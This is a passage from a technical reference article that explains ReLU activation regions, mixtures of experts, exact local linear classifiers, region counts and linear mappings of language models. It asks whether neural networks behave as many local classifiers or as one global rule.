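# Neural Networks as Collections of Local Classifiers or as One Global Rule

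## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse", "car" or "aeroplane" for a photograph. Many image classifiers are neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network labels a collection of example photographs correctly. Training rewards correct labels but does not prescribe how the network reaches them, so two classifiers with the same accuracy can use quite different methods.

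Suppose one image classifier checks every photograph for the shape of a horse. Another recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag in the corner. If the test photographs carry the same tags as the training photographs, the two may score equally well, and the difference appears only when somebody crops out the tag or pastes it onto a picture of a car. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real model that relied on such a tag for some of its horse pictures, although that model was not a deep neural network.

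The hypothesis that a neural network is a collection of local classifiers extends the tag-and-shape case to networks in general. On this view, a trained network amounts to many specialised rules, each determining the output for some part of the inputs. The rival description is a single global rule that relates inputs to outputs across everything the network is likely to receive.

### Scores, boundaries and hidden units

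A classifier usually computes a score, or logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest score. If "horse" scores 4.1 and "car" scores 1.3, the answer is "horse". The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs on which they tie for the highest score, and a decision region is the set of all inputs that receive the same class. In a linear classifier each score is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, so the boundary between two classes is flat, while a neural network can produce boundaries that bend.

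They do so with hidden units, which sit in layers between the input and the scores. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through a simple function. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z), so a sum of 2.3 passes through unchanged and a sum of −0.7 becomes 0. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, call a unit "on" when z is zero or more and "off" when it is negative. A unit that is off contributes nothing to the next layer, so different inputs use different parts of the same network. This switching is why the hypothesis could apply to ordinary networks, because a ReLU network is exactly linear as long as none of its units switches.

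### Local and global explanations

The words "local" and "global" also describe explanations. According to *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability in language processing, a local explanation describes the mechanism behind an individual prediction, while a global explanation describes the mechanism across the entire data distribution. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) uses "local" more broadly, for either a single observation or a subset of the possible inputs. The broader usage applies to a rule that covers a group of inputs.

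*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) gives a formal version. A set of features is a local sufficient reason for an input if holding those features at their values in that input keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. It is a global sufficient reason if this is true for every input. In the imagined tag-reading classifier, the corner of the picture could be a local sufficient reason for a tagged photograph but could not be a global one.

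The kind of explanation people want depends on its purpose. Wall, Cunningham and Walsh (2002), in *Explaining Predictions from a Neural Network Ensemble One at a Time*, contrast fertility researchers, who want a general model of when treatment succeeds, with emergency doctors, who need a reason for one decision about one patient. LIME, a widely known local method, serves the second purpose. Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) explain in *SpecXAI* that LIME perturbs an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model that is valid only near that input.

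Any classifier's predictions can be explained locally, even a linear one's, so a local explanation is no evidence that a network contains local rules. Whether the explanations vary between inputs is more informative. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with classifiers that separate species of iris. Their linear model used sepal width for every flower, while their nonlinear model used different combinations of sepal width and length for different flowers. The hypothesis predicts this kind of variation, but a single smoothly curved boundary also produces it.

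### Committees and gated specialists

People who call a network "an ensemble of classifiers" may mean either of two arrangements. One is a committee, in which every member produces an answer for every input and the system averages the answers or takes a majority vote. Wall and colleagues built committees of five networks to predict which children with bronchiolitis should stay in hospital overnight. Each network learned the whole task from its own random resample of the data, which covered 132 cases. Single networks were right 69 per cent of the time on average and the committees 73 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between rounds of testing.

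The other arrangement is a set of specialists with a gate, which decides from the input whose answer counts. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, gave it its classic form. In slightly different notation from theirs, the combined output is

y = g₁(x)f₁(x) + g₂(x)f₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)fₙ(x),

or, for short, y = Σ gᵢ(x)fᵢ(x). Here fᵢ(x) is the output of specialist i, itself a small network, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives it. The gate is another network. It computes a number for each specialist, exponentiates it, and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. When one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, the output is in effect that of a single specialist. If the gate gave every specialist the weight 1/n on every input, the same formula would describe an averaging committee. What makes specialists of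 the members, then, is a gate that varies with the input and concentrates its weight.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that the obvious way to train such a system, which compares the desired output d with the blended output, works against concentration. Suppose two specialists with equal weights output 0 and 2 when the right answer is 1. The blend is exactly 1, so the error is zero even though both specialists are wrong. Because specialists can learn to cancel each other's mistakes in this way, many end up contributing to every case. Their remedy was to treat the gate as picking one specialist at random, with probability gᵢ, and to train on the expected error of the one picked, Σ gᵢ(d − fᵢ)². In the example that error is 1, so both specialists must now learn to give the whole answer. Training under this rule also shifts the gate's weight towards any specialist whose error is below the weighted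 average. For their simulations they used a logarithmic variant, which corrects the best-fitting specialist fastest early in training, when the plain version can correct it slowest.

"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tests the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with two resonance frequencies of the voice as the only inputs and specialists that could each draw just one straight boundary. The vowels form two pairs that overlap. In the run traced in detail, one specialist separated the first pair, and two others shared the second, joining their straight lines to approximate a slightly curved boundary. The remaining specialists received practically no weight. Ordinary networks of about the same size needed roughly twice as many passes through the data, but every system reached the same accuracy, 90 per cent on speakers it had not heard, so accuracy could not be used here to distinguish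 a set of specialists from a single network. The paper attributes the tie to the data, in which small shifts of the boundaries left the same examples misclassified.

In *Disjunctive Normal Networks*, Sajjadi, Seyedhosseini and Tasdizen (2014) review a related line of classifiers that first cluster the data and then fit a simple rule in each cluster. They also propose a network that represents a class as a union of flat-sided shapes. Mixtures of experts are still used. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) distinguishes dense gating, which weights all the experts, from sparse gating, which computes the output from only the k experts with the highest gate scores.

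Committees and specialists can also overlap. Wall and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that the members of a voting committee specialise in different parts of the problem without anyone arranging it. In *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), the specialisation is deliberate. The networks were trained with a loss that divides the classes among them, and in the paper's visualisations they became insensitive to classes outside their own share.

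Engineers built the specialists into all the gated systems. An ordinary network has no separate gate, but it still fits the formula. Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, show that any ReLU network equals a sum Σ gᵢ(x)fᵢ(x), in which each specialist is a path through one hidden unit per layer. A path's gate is 1 if all its units are on and 0 otherwise, and its specialist's output is a linear function of the input. A network with four hidden layers of 16 units has 16⁴ = 65,536 such paths, and if half the units in each layer are on, 4,096 of them contribute at once. The paths also share weights, so changing one weight between two hidden layers alters the output of 256 paths and can open or close the gates of others. Since any ReLU network can be written as a mixture, the fact that one can be is little evidence that it contains specialists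 in the 1991 sense, where one expert handles a case and shares no weights with the others.

### Three meanings of "region"

If rules are local, each one applies only within some region of inputs. Papers group inputs into regions in several ways, and a result about one grouping may not hold for another.

The geometric grouping sorts inputs by activation pattern, the list of which hidden units are on and which are off for a given input. All inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Sudjianto and colleagues show that each region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, and that the regions fill the input space without overlap. Many authors speak instead of "linear regions", which are not quite the same. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) explain in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that several activation regions can share one linear function, for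 instance when a whole layer is off. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces inconsistencies in earlier papers to competing definitions of "linear region".

Inputs can also belong together because the network classifies them on the same evidence, such as a horse's outline or a tag in the corner of a photograph. Researchers call this shared evidence a prediction strategy, and they look for such groups with attribution methods, which score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A group need not form a connected region of the input space. For example, two photographs with the same kind of tag may have almost no pixels in common outside the corner.

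Finally, a region can consist of inputs that the same components of the network process. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) define a circuit as a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that is responsible for a behaviour. They test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means replacing those contributions with neutral ones or with values from another input. Faithfulness is the share of the full network's performance that remains, on a scale where 1 matches the full network and 0 matches a baseline with the circuit itself ablated.

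Whether examples use "the same components" depends on the size of the units counted. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each example of six tasks in five language models and measured how much of it consisted of units that recurred in at least half of the examples. With one common attribution method, the median was 88.6 per cent when the units were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, and 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons. The same examples therefore appear to share one region when the larger units are counted, but hardly any region when individual neurons are.

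Photographs in the same linear region can be classified on different evidence, as a small invented classifier shows. Let t be 1 if a photograph carries the tag and 0 otherwise, let s be 1 if it shows the shape of a horse and 0 otherwise, and let the answer be "horse" whenever 3t + 2s − 1 is positive. The classifier has no hidden units, so it has a single linear region. But a photograph with only the tag gets its positive score from the tag, while one with only the shape gets it from the shape. An attribution method that multiplies each feature by its weight would put the two in different groups. Conversely, in a real network, a slight change in brightness can switch one hidden unit and move a photograph into a new activation region without changing the evidence for its class.

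### What a strong form of the hypothesis requires

In its loosest form the hypothesis holds only that a network treats different inputs differently, and any nonlinear classifier satisfies that. A form strong enough to be wrong needs three conditions:

1. The inputs divide into groups.
2. Each group's rule works on that group and fails elsewhere.
3. An experimenter can remove or change one rule without disturbing the others.

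These conditions are this reference's working definition, not a standard one from the literature.

The requirement that inputs divide into groups is very weak on its own, because any set of inputs can be divided, even if each group contains only one input. A meaningful division must reflect how the network works and hold for new inputs as well as the ones used to find it.

A local rule must fail on other inputs, since otherwise a general rule could be mistaken for a local one. If a shape test discovered on tagged photographs works just as well on all the others, it isn't local. A transfer test checks for this by taking a rule or circuit from one group of inputs and measuring how well it works on another. Rai and colleagues found a circuit that clearly failed to transfer, though between two tasks rather than between groups within one task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model,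 their circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on identifying which object is in which box, which is worse than the ablated baseline.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet in an ordinary network. The experts of Jacobs and colleagues nearly meet it by design, because a wrong answer changes only the weights of the responsible expert and the gate. When rules share weights, changing one rule can change the others. Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy on that task about as much as ablating a different task's circuit did. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points under one attribution method and 5.4 under another. When they ablated circuits of individual neurons instead, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit.

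## How a ReLU network applies one linear classifier per region

The activation regions of a ReLU network group its inputs without a separate search, and within each region the network computes a single linear function of the input. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, a method that writes out each region's linear classifier and boundaries. Sudjianto and colleagues later put the ReLU case into a compact matrix form and called the procedure unwrapping, and both derivations consist mostly of substitution.

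### From switches to a matrix product

Consider a network with two hidden layers and one output score s, where a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Write the input features as a column x, the weights into the first hidden layer as a matrix W₀ with one row per unit, and that layer's constants as b₀. The units' sums are then W₀x + b₀. ReLU keeps the sums of units that are on and sets the rest to zero, which is the same as multiplying each sum by 1 or by 0. If D₁ is the diagonal matrix that holds these ones and zeros, the first layer's output is

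h₁ = D₁(W₀x + b₀).

The second hidden layer treats h₁ in the same way, and the score is a weighted sum of what comes out:

h₂ = D₂(W₁h₁ + b₁)

s = w₂h₂ + b₂

Substituting the first line into the second and the second into the third gives

s = (w₂D₂W₁D₁W₀)x + (w₂D₂W₁D₁b₀ + w₂D₂b₁ + b₂).

The first bracket is a row of weights, one per input feature, and the second is a single number. Both depend on the input only through D₁ and D₂, which record the activation pattern. Inputs in the same activation region share a pattern, so they share these weights and this number, which together make up the region's local linear classifier. The derivation is exact, and each extra hidden layer adds one more D and one more W to the product.

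With several classes, w₂ becomes a matrix with one row per class, so each class gets its own local weights. Chu and colleagues also include the softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the boundary between two classes is still flat inside a region. Their version covers any activation function made of straight pieces, such as a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small slope instead of by zero. If that slope is 0.01, the diagonal of D holds ones and 0.01s.

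### Why the regions have flat sides

A first-layer unit is on when its sum, a linear function of the input, is at least zero. The boundary between on and off is therefore a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in higher dimensions, and the unit is on everywhere on one side of it. A second-layer unit's sum depends on which first-layer units are on, so it is linear wherever that pattern is fixed, but not over the whole input space. Its boundary is straight until it meets the boundary of a first-layer unit, where it can bend.

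Fixing the whole pattern therefore gives one linear inequality per hidden unit, and the activation region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of them. This set is a convex polytope, so it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its inputs. Chu and colleagues count two inequalities per unit in their general proof, because a straight piece of an activation function can have two ends. They note that many of the inequalities are redundant and remove those before interpreting a region's boundaries.

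### A worked example with six hidden units

Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the division with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and hidden layers of two and four units. The first layer computes the sums (x₂ − x₁)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Call their values after ReLU p and q. The four second-layer sums are then

- p + q/4 − 0.3
- p/2 + q/3 − 0.3
- p/3 + q/2 − 0.3
- p/4 + q − 0.3

These weights divide the square from −1 to 1 into 22 activation regions. The original example gives no output weights, so the output weights (1, −1, −1, 1) and output constant −0.2 were added here to turn it into a classifier. The table shows how the network processes two inputs. In the patterns, a semicolon separates the two layers.

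| | A = (0.2, 0.8) | B = (−0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer sums | 0.424, 0.707 | 0.424, −0.283 |
| Second-layer sums | 0.301, 0.148, 0.195, 0.513 | 0.124, −0.088, −0.159, −0.194 |
| Activation pattern | (1,1; 1,1,1,1) | (1,0; 1,0,0,0) |
| Local linear classifier | 0.589x₂ − 0.2 | −0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂ − 0.5 |
| Score | +0.271 | −0.076 |

At A every unit is on, so both D matrices leave everything unchanged. The output weights combine the second layer into (5/12)p + (5/12)q. Since p + q = √2·x₂, x₁ cancels and the weight on x₂ is (5/12)·√2 ≈ 0.589. At B only the first unit of each layer is on, so the score is (x₂ − x₁)/√2 − 0.3 − 0.2, where the 0.3 comes from the second layer and the 0.2 from the output.

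Applying B's classifier to A gives −0.076, which puts A in the wrong class. B gets the same score because its classifier depends only on the difference x₂ − x₁, which is 0.6 for both inputs. Applying A's classifier to B gives −0.141, which is the wrong score but the right class. Whether a local classifier fails outside its region can therefore depend on whether one compares scores or classes.

An activation region can contain one class or both. The region around B is a strip that contains both. Its six inequalities reduce to three: x₁ + x₂ must be negative, and x₂ − x₁ must lie between 0.424 and 0.849. The decision boundary runs through the strip along the line x₂ − x₁ = 0.707. The input (−0.6, 0.15) has the same activation pattern and local classifier as B, but it scores +0.030, so the network assigns it to the other class. In A's region, the score never falls below 0.1, so every input gets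 the positive class.

A's classifier gives x₁ no weight. With x₂ held at 0.8, x₁ can move from about −0.77 to 0.77 without changing the score. Yet x₁ appears in all six inequalities that define the region, so it helps determine whether this classifier applies. Chu and colleagues therefore use the local weights to explain the score, and the coefficients in the inequalities, which they call polytope boundary features, to explain why the input is in that region. In the gated formula y = Σ gᵢ(x)fᵢ(x), the weights describe the specialist fᵢ and the inequalities describe the gate gᵢ.

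The layers also limit which patterns can occur. Six units could form 64 patterns, but some, such as (1,0; 0,0,1,1), are impossible. When the second unit in the first layer is off, q is zero, and the four second-layer units switch on in order as p passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, so the third can never be on while the first is off.

The 22 classifiers also depend on one another. Together they have 66 numbers, two weights and a constant for each, all computed from the network's 23 weights and constants. Halving the first output weight lowers the score at A from 0.271 to 0.121 and the score at B from −0.076 to −0.138. The exact division into regions therefore does not meet the requirement that an experimenter can change one rule without disturbing the others.

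### Exact classifiers on real images

OpenBox runs the training examples through the network and computes the classifier for each new pattern, so it does not need to list every region. Chu and colleagues tried this on small networks, with hidden layers of eight and two units, that separated photographs of ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers. On 600 test images from each pair, the local classifiers reproduced the network's probabilities exactly. The linear models that LIME fitted came close for boots and bags but differed greatly for coats and pullovers, and some of their "probabilities" fell outside the range from 0 to 1. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the image and its nearest neighbour identical explanations because both lay in the same region.

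Chu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, which uses one linear classifier for all inputs. On boots and bags it classified 99.7 per cent of test images correctly, against 99.9 per cent for the network, so dividing the inputs into regions gained almost nothing. The gap was larger on coats and pullovers, at 83.9 per cent against 86.8. Finding many local classifiers in a network is therefore weak evidence that the task needs them.

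Some of the classifiers were hard to read even though they were exact. For boots, the weights in the most populated region highlighted the ankle and heel. For coats and pullovers, they captured more detail than logistic regression but looked cluttered. When the network was trained under constraints that pushed its weights to be non-negative and mostly zero, the collar and breast of the coat stood out more clearly, and test accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

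### Convolutional, recurrent and graph networks

Most practical networks are more elaborate than a stack of fully connected layers, but many still consist of linear steps and ReLUs. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, extend the derivation to graph networks, which process data attached to the nodes of a graph. Each layer multiplies its input by two matrices, one that mixes neighbouring nodes and one that mixes the features within each node. Writing the input as one long column combines these into one multiplication by a larger matrix, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

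Convolutional and recurrent networks are special cases. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across an image, which is equivalent to multiplying the image by a large matrix with many zeros and repeated entries. A recurrent network with ReLU units applies the same matrix at every time step. If a convolutional network also uses max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, the pattern must also record which value was largest, and this condition is again a set of linear inequalities.

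The linear form no longer holds when a network multiplies the outputs of two layers, as long short-term memory (LSTM) networks do. Inside a region, each output may be linear in the input, but their product is quadratic, and further multiplications raise the degree. Villani and McBurney therefore describe these networks with higher-order forms instead of linear models.

They also prove that every feedforward ReLU network equals a decision tree. Each branch tests whether the units are on or off, layer by layer, and ends in a leaf that holds a linear function. The tree reproduces the network exactly, though they acknowledge that finding and storing all its leaves is a challenge. A description of the whole network can therefore be just an organised list of its local classifiers.

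SHAP, a widely used attribution method, scores a feature by how the prediction changes when the feature's actual value replaces a baseline value, averaged over different sets of the other features. For a linear function, this score is the feature's weight times its difference from the baseline. Villani and McBurney also show that this shortcut works for a ReLU network if every mixture of actual and baseline values stays in the same region. In the six-unit network with a baseline of zero, replacing x₂ alone at A gives (0.2, 0), which is in a different region because the first hidden unit is off, so the shortcut no longer applies.

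### Smooth activations and language models

Large language models rarely use plain ReLU. Many use smooth alternatives such as Swish, which in its simplest form multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1 that rises gradually with z. For z = 2, the multiplier is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. For z = 1, the multiplier and the output are both 0.731. One can still write a layer as a diagonal matrix times its sums, but the diagonal entries now change with every small change in the input, so no group of neighbouring inputs shares one matrix and there are no flat-sided regions.

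Attention and normalisation, two other components of language models, behave similarly. Attention gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the text. Normalisation divides a list of numbers by a measure of their overall size. Both steps become linear if the attention weights and the divisor are held at their values for one particular text.

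*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) uses this to write a model's whole computation for one text as a linear operation. The method runs the model normally, freezes the multipliers, attention weights and divisors at the values they took, then differentiates what remains to get one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token) by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the output from which the model chooses the next token. With high-precision arithmetic, the relative error was below one part in ten trillion for models including Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, the largest of which had about 14 billion weights.

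The matrices hold for that text only, so each new sequence needs new ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), called the models "locally linear", while the later version uses "pointwise" linear. According to Golden, the matrices become extremely different a short distance from the input. He adds that this may matter less for language models than for other networks, because real text uses only certain points in embedding space.

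A multiplier can easily match a function at a single point. If a function turns 2 into 12, "multiply by 6" gives the right answer at 2, whatever the function does to other numbers. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own steps, but their accuracy on the input that produced them is not evidence that they apply to any wider group of inputs. They also may not show how the output responds to a small change in the input. In the Swish example at z = 2, the frozen multiplier is 0.881, but the true rate of change is 1.091 because increasing z also increases the multiplier. For a ReLU network, the two numbers are equal everywhere except at a switching point.

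Golden does find some structure in the matrices. For the phrase "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main directions in the later-layer matrices of Qwen 3 14B correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "coast", along with likely next words. In a pilot with one example for each of three models, he took a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" and blended its effect into the processing of unrelated phrases. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix evidently carries content from the phrase it came from, so it can be used to steer the model. But if it captured a rule that both phrases shared, the model should have continued the second phrase as it usually does.

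A linear form can give the right answer for each input and still be meaningless. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, built image classifiers that compute a separate set of pixel weights for every image and sum the weighted pixels to make the prediction. The simplest version classified synthetic shapes accurately, but its weights picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. The paper attributes this to a shortcut, in which the network computes the answer first and then produces weights that yield it. Versions whose design forced the weights to follow the layout of the image did much better. These networks were purpose-built, so the linear forms of ordinary networks may still be meaningful, but reproducing the output is not enough to show that they are.

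### Conditioning on a path instead of a whole pattern

Activation regions can also be too narrow to be useful, since many regions of a trained network contain just one training example. In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) propose fixing the states of only some units. They define a path as any connected set of hidden units, so it may include several units per layer, unlike the paths of Lorik and colleagues. A path that reaches through every layer again has a linear function that counts towards the score only when all the path's units are on. The other units may be on or off, so one path can cover many activation regions.

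In the six-unit network, the path through the first unit of each layer contributes (x₂ − x₁)/√2 to the score at both A and B, even though A and B have different activation patterns. The path is active in four of the five regions where the first layer's first unit is on and its second is off, and in several more where both are on. The inputs on which the path is active need not form a convex set, because they are a union of regions.

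The path has wider coverage but gives an incomplete explanation. It contributes +0.424 at both A and B, so it cannot explain why A gets the positive class and B the negative one. At B, the constants outweigh it. At A, seven other active paths add a total of 0.047, and the second-layer constants cancel out. Adding up all the active paths and the constants gives the ordinary local classifier.

To choose a path for a real image, Lim and colleagues work backwards from the output and keep the units in each layer that most favour a given class. If the path stops before the input, they use the exact linear function that the earlier layers compute for that image. Such a path still depends on the activation pattern of those earlier layers, so it covers fewer regions than a path that reaches the input.

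They tested the method on VGG-16, a convolutional network, using photographs from ten classes. One test reveals an image's pixels in order of the importance an explanation assigns them, and the score is higher the sooner the network recognises the object. The selected paths scored 0.936, compared with 0.822 for the region's exact local weights and 0.883 for those weights multiplied by the pixel values. A second test removes the most important pixels first, so lower scores are better. The paths scored 0.179 and the two versions of the local classifier scored 0.255 and 0.215, but two other attribution methods did slightly better than the paths. Hiding or revealing pixels changes the activation pattern, so both tests take the local classifier outside the region where it is exact.

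Separate paths sometimes matched recognisable evidence. In one photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another the ears. When the network mistook a mantis for a prison, the path for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars. Lim and colleagues chose each path using the image it explained, so these examples do not show that the same path picks out the same evidence in other photographs.

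## How many regions there are and how far their classifiers agree

Each activation region has its own local linear classifier. The six-unit network has 22 regions, and networks of practical size have far too many to list. The number of effectively different rules depends on both how many classifiers there are and how similar they are, since a thousand nearly identical classifiers would behave like one.

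### The largest possible number and the usual number

A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns. When there are few inputs, geometry sets a much lower limit. The boundaries of n units in a single hidden layer can divide a space of d dimensions into at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. For 16 units and two inputs this gives 1 + 16 + 120 = 137, far below 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

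Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, start from this formula and show why extra layers can raise the maximum exponentially. They describe a layer as folding the input space. For example, a layer that computes the absolute values of two inputs folds the four quadrants of the plane onto one another, so whatever later layers compute applies in all four. With a single input, four units can fold an interval into four equal segments. Three such layers, with 12 units in total, can produce 4³ = 64 linear pieces, while 12 units in one layer can produce at most 13. The 64 pieces are copies or mirror images of one another, so a large count can come from repeating one computation in many places.

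Only suitable weights produce such folds. Montúfar and colleagues note that small changes to the weights do not destroy the regions, so networks with very many regions are not isolated cases, but they may still be very rare. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) summarises Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the number of regions in trained networks typically grows as a power of the number of hidden units, with the number of inputs as the exponent. Along a straight line through the input space of an untrained network, the number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of units.

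It is also hard to train a network to use the regions that its design allows. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce one-input functions made of straight pieces. By their theorem, a function with 16 pieces needs at least five hidden units, but the smallest network that learned it reliably had 144. No network learned a function with 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 units.

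Exact counts are now possible for small networks. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) starts in one region and finds the boundaries that cross it using linear programming, which can test whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. It then steps over each boundary into the next region and continues until it finds no new regions. The table gives its counts for trained networks with one hidden layer, next to the maximum from the formula.

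| Hidden units | Found, two inputs | Maximum, two inputs | Found, five inputs | Maximum, five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 | 137 | 2,684 | 6,885 |
| 32 | 218 | 529 | 62,027 | 242,825 |
| 64 | 742 | 2,081 | 2,149,855 | 8,303,633 |

The counts cover only inputs between −1 and 1, while the maxima cover the whole input space. Even so, the networks had between a quarter and two-fifths of the maximum number of regions. The data sets had 200 points each, so more than 99.99 per cent of the regions in the largest network contained no training example.

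The number of regions also depends heavily on the network's design. Wei and colleagues trained several networks on "two moons", a simple set of points that form two interlocking crescents. One design had 7,026 regions after training, and the same design with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, had 21,263. Both were trained on the same points, so the number of regions does not measure how many rules the task requires.

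### Fewer regions on harder tasks

A harder task does not always make a given network use more regions. Qi and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units on random points in a square. They labeled the points at random, so that no general pattern could help, and made the task harder by adding points. The network had about 1,151 regions before training. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had 1,950 regions with 200 points and 3,929 with 500, but only 1,502 with 2,000 points, 452 with 5,000 and 68 with 10,000.

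With 10,000 points the network failed to form an effective decision boundary, so the low count reflects failed training rather than a simpler rule. The size of the drop depends on the training procedure. With 5,000 points, a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) left 962 regions instead of 452. In a similar test with three inputs, which ran for only 100 passes, the count for networks of the same size fell from 12,209 with 10,000 points to 6,163 with 100,000.

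### Regions with one training example or none

For data with many inputs, most occupied regions hold a single example. Sattelberg and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Their simplest network had one hidden layer of 128 units and labelled 96.0 per cent of the test images correctly. Fewer than 1 per cent of the images shared a region with another image. This is unsurprising with only 70,000 images. Each image has 784 pixels, so the network has more inputs than units and the formula allows all 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

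Sudjianto and colleagues also found many tiny regions in other data. A network trained on about 7,900 credit applications placed them in 7,423 regions. In 98.2 per cent of these regions, all the applications had the same outcome, often because the region held only one. For points arranged in two concentric circles, 84.9 per cent of the regions contained a single class. A single-class region may hold several examples, but they don't indicate where a boundary between the classes should run inside it.

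Smaller networks, such as those of Chu and colleagues, have more training cases in each region. On home loan data, a network with two layers of five units had 62 occupied regions, and the largest contained 2,303 of about 6,600 training cases.

The tiny regions make it hard to argue that each region has learned its own rule. A local linear classifier for MNIST has 785 numbers for each digit, one per pixel and a constant. A single labelled image cannot determine them, because countless sets of weights would give that image the right label. If fewer than 1 per cent of all images share a region, nearly every test image falls in a region without any training image, yet the network labels 96 per cent of them correctly. The local classifiers in those regions must rely on what the network learned from images in other regions, through the weights that all regions share.

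### Why neighbouring classifiers resemble each other

Two regions that share a boundary normally differ in the state of just one hidden unit, as Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. The matrix form of the network shows how much one unit can change. In the earlier example with two hidden layers, the local weights were w₂D₂W₁D₁W₀. Suppose that an input crosses a boundary and switches on unit k of the first layer. One diagonal entry of D₁ then changes from 0 to 1 while everything else stays the same, so the local weights change by

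a·rₖ, where a = w₂D₂W₁eₖ.

Here rₖ is the row of W₀ that holds the unit's incoming weights, and eₖ is a column with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The number a measures how strongly the unit's output affects the score, given which units are on in the next layer.

With several classes, *a* becomes a column with one number per class, and the change is a column multiplied by a row, which is called a "rank one" matrix. The weights for every class move in the same direction rₖ, but by different amounts. When a unit in a later layer switches, the change has the same form, with that unit's own local weights in place of rₖ.

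The constant in the local classifier also changes, by abₖ, where bₖ is the unit's constant. The score therefore changes by a(rₖx + bₖ), where rₖx + bₖ is the sum that the unit receives. That sum is zero on the boundary, so the two classifiers give the same score there. The difference between their scores grows only gradually as the input moves away from the boundary.

A rank-one change is simple but can be large. In the six-unit network, when the first unit of the first layer is on and the second is off, the score depends only on p = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. As p increases, the four units of the second layer switch on one after another, which produces five activation regions.

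| Value of p | Second-layer units on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | None | −0.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | First | p − 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | First two | p/2 − 0.2 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | First three | p/6 + 0.1 |
| Above 1.2 | All four | 5p/12 − 0.2 |

At p = 0.6 the second and third formulas both give 0.1, so the score does not jump. But the weight on p halves there and falls to a third of that at the next boundary, because one unit makes a large difference in a network this small.

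Still, the five regions follow one decision rule, because the network chooses the positive class exactly when p is above 0.5. The second formula, p − 0.5, would give the right class in all five regions, although it would usually give the wrong score. The fourth formula would not, because it is positive for every value of p in the table. Several different local classifiers can therefore follow a single rule for choosing the class, though some match it more closely than others.

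In a large network each unit usually contributes a smaller share of the output, so Black and colleagues expect nearby regions to transform inputs in similar ways on average, as long as no unit has unusually large weights. The argument is much weaker for distant regions, because two images whose patterns differ in many units are separated by many rank-one changes, which may cancel or add up.

### Trying local classifiers outside their regions

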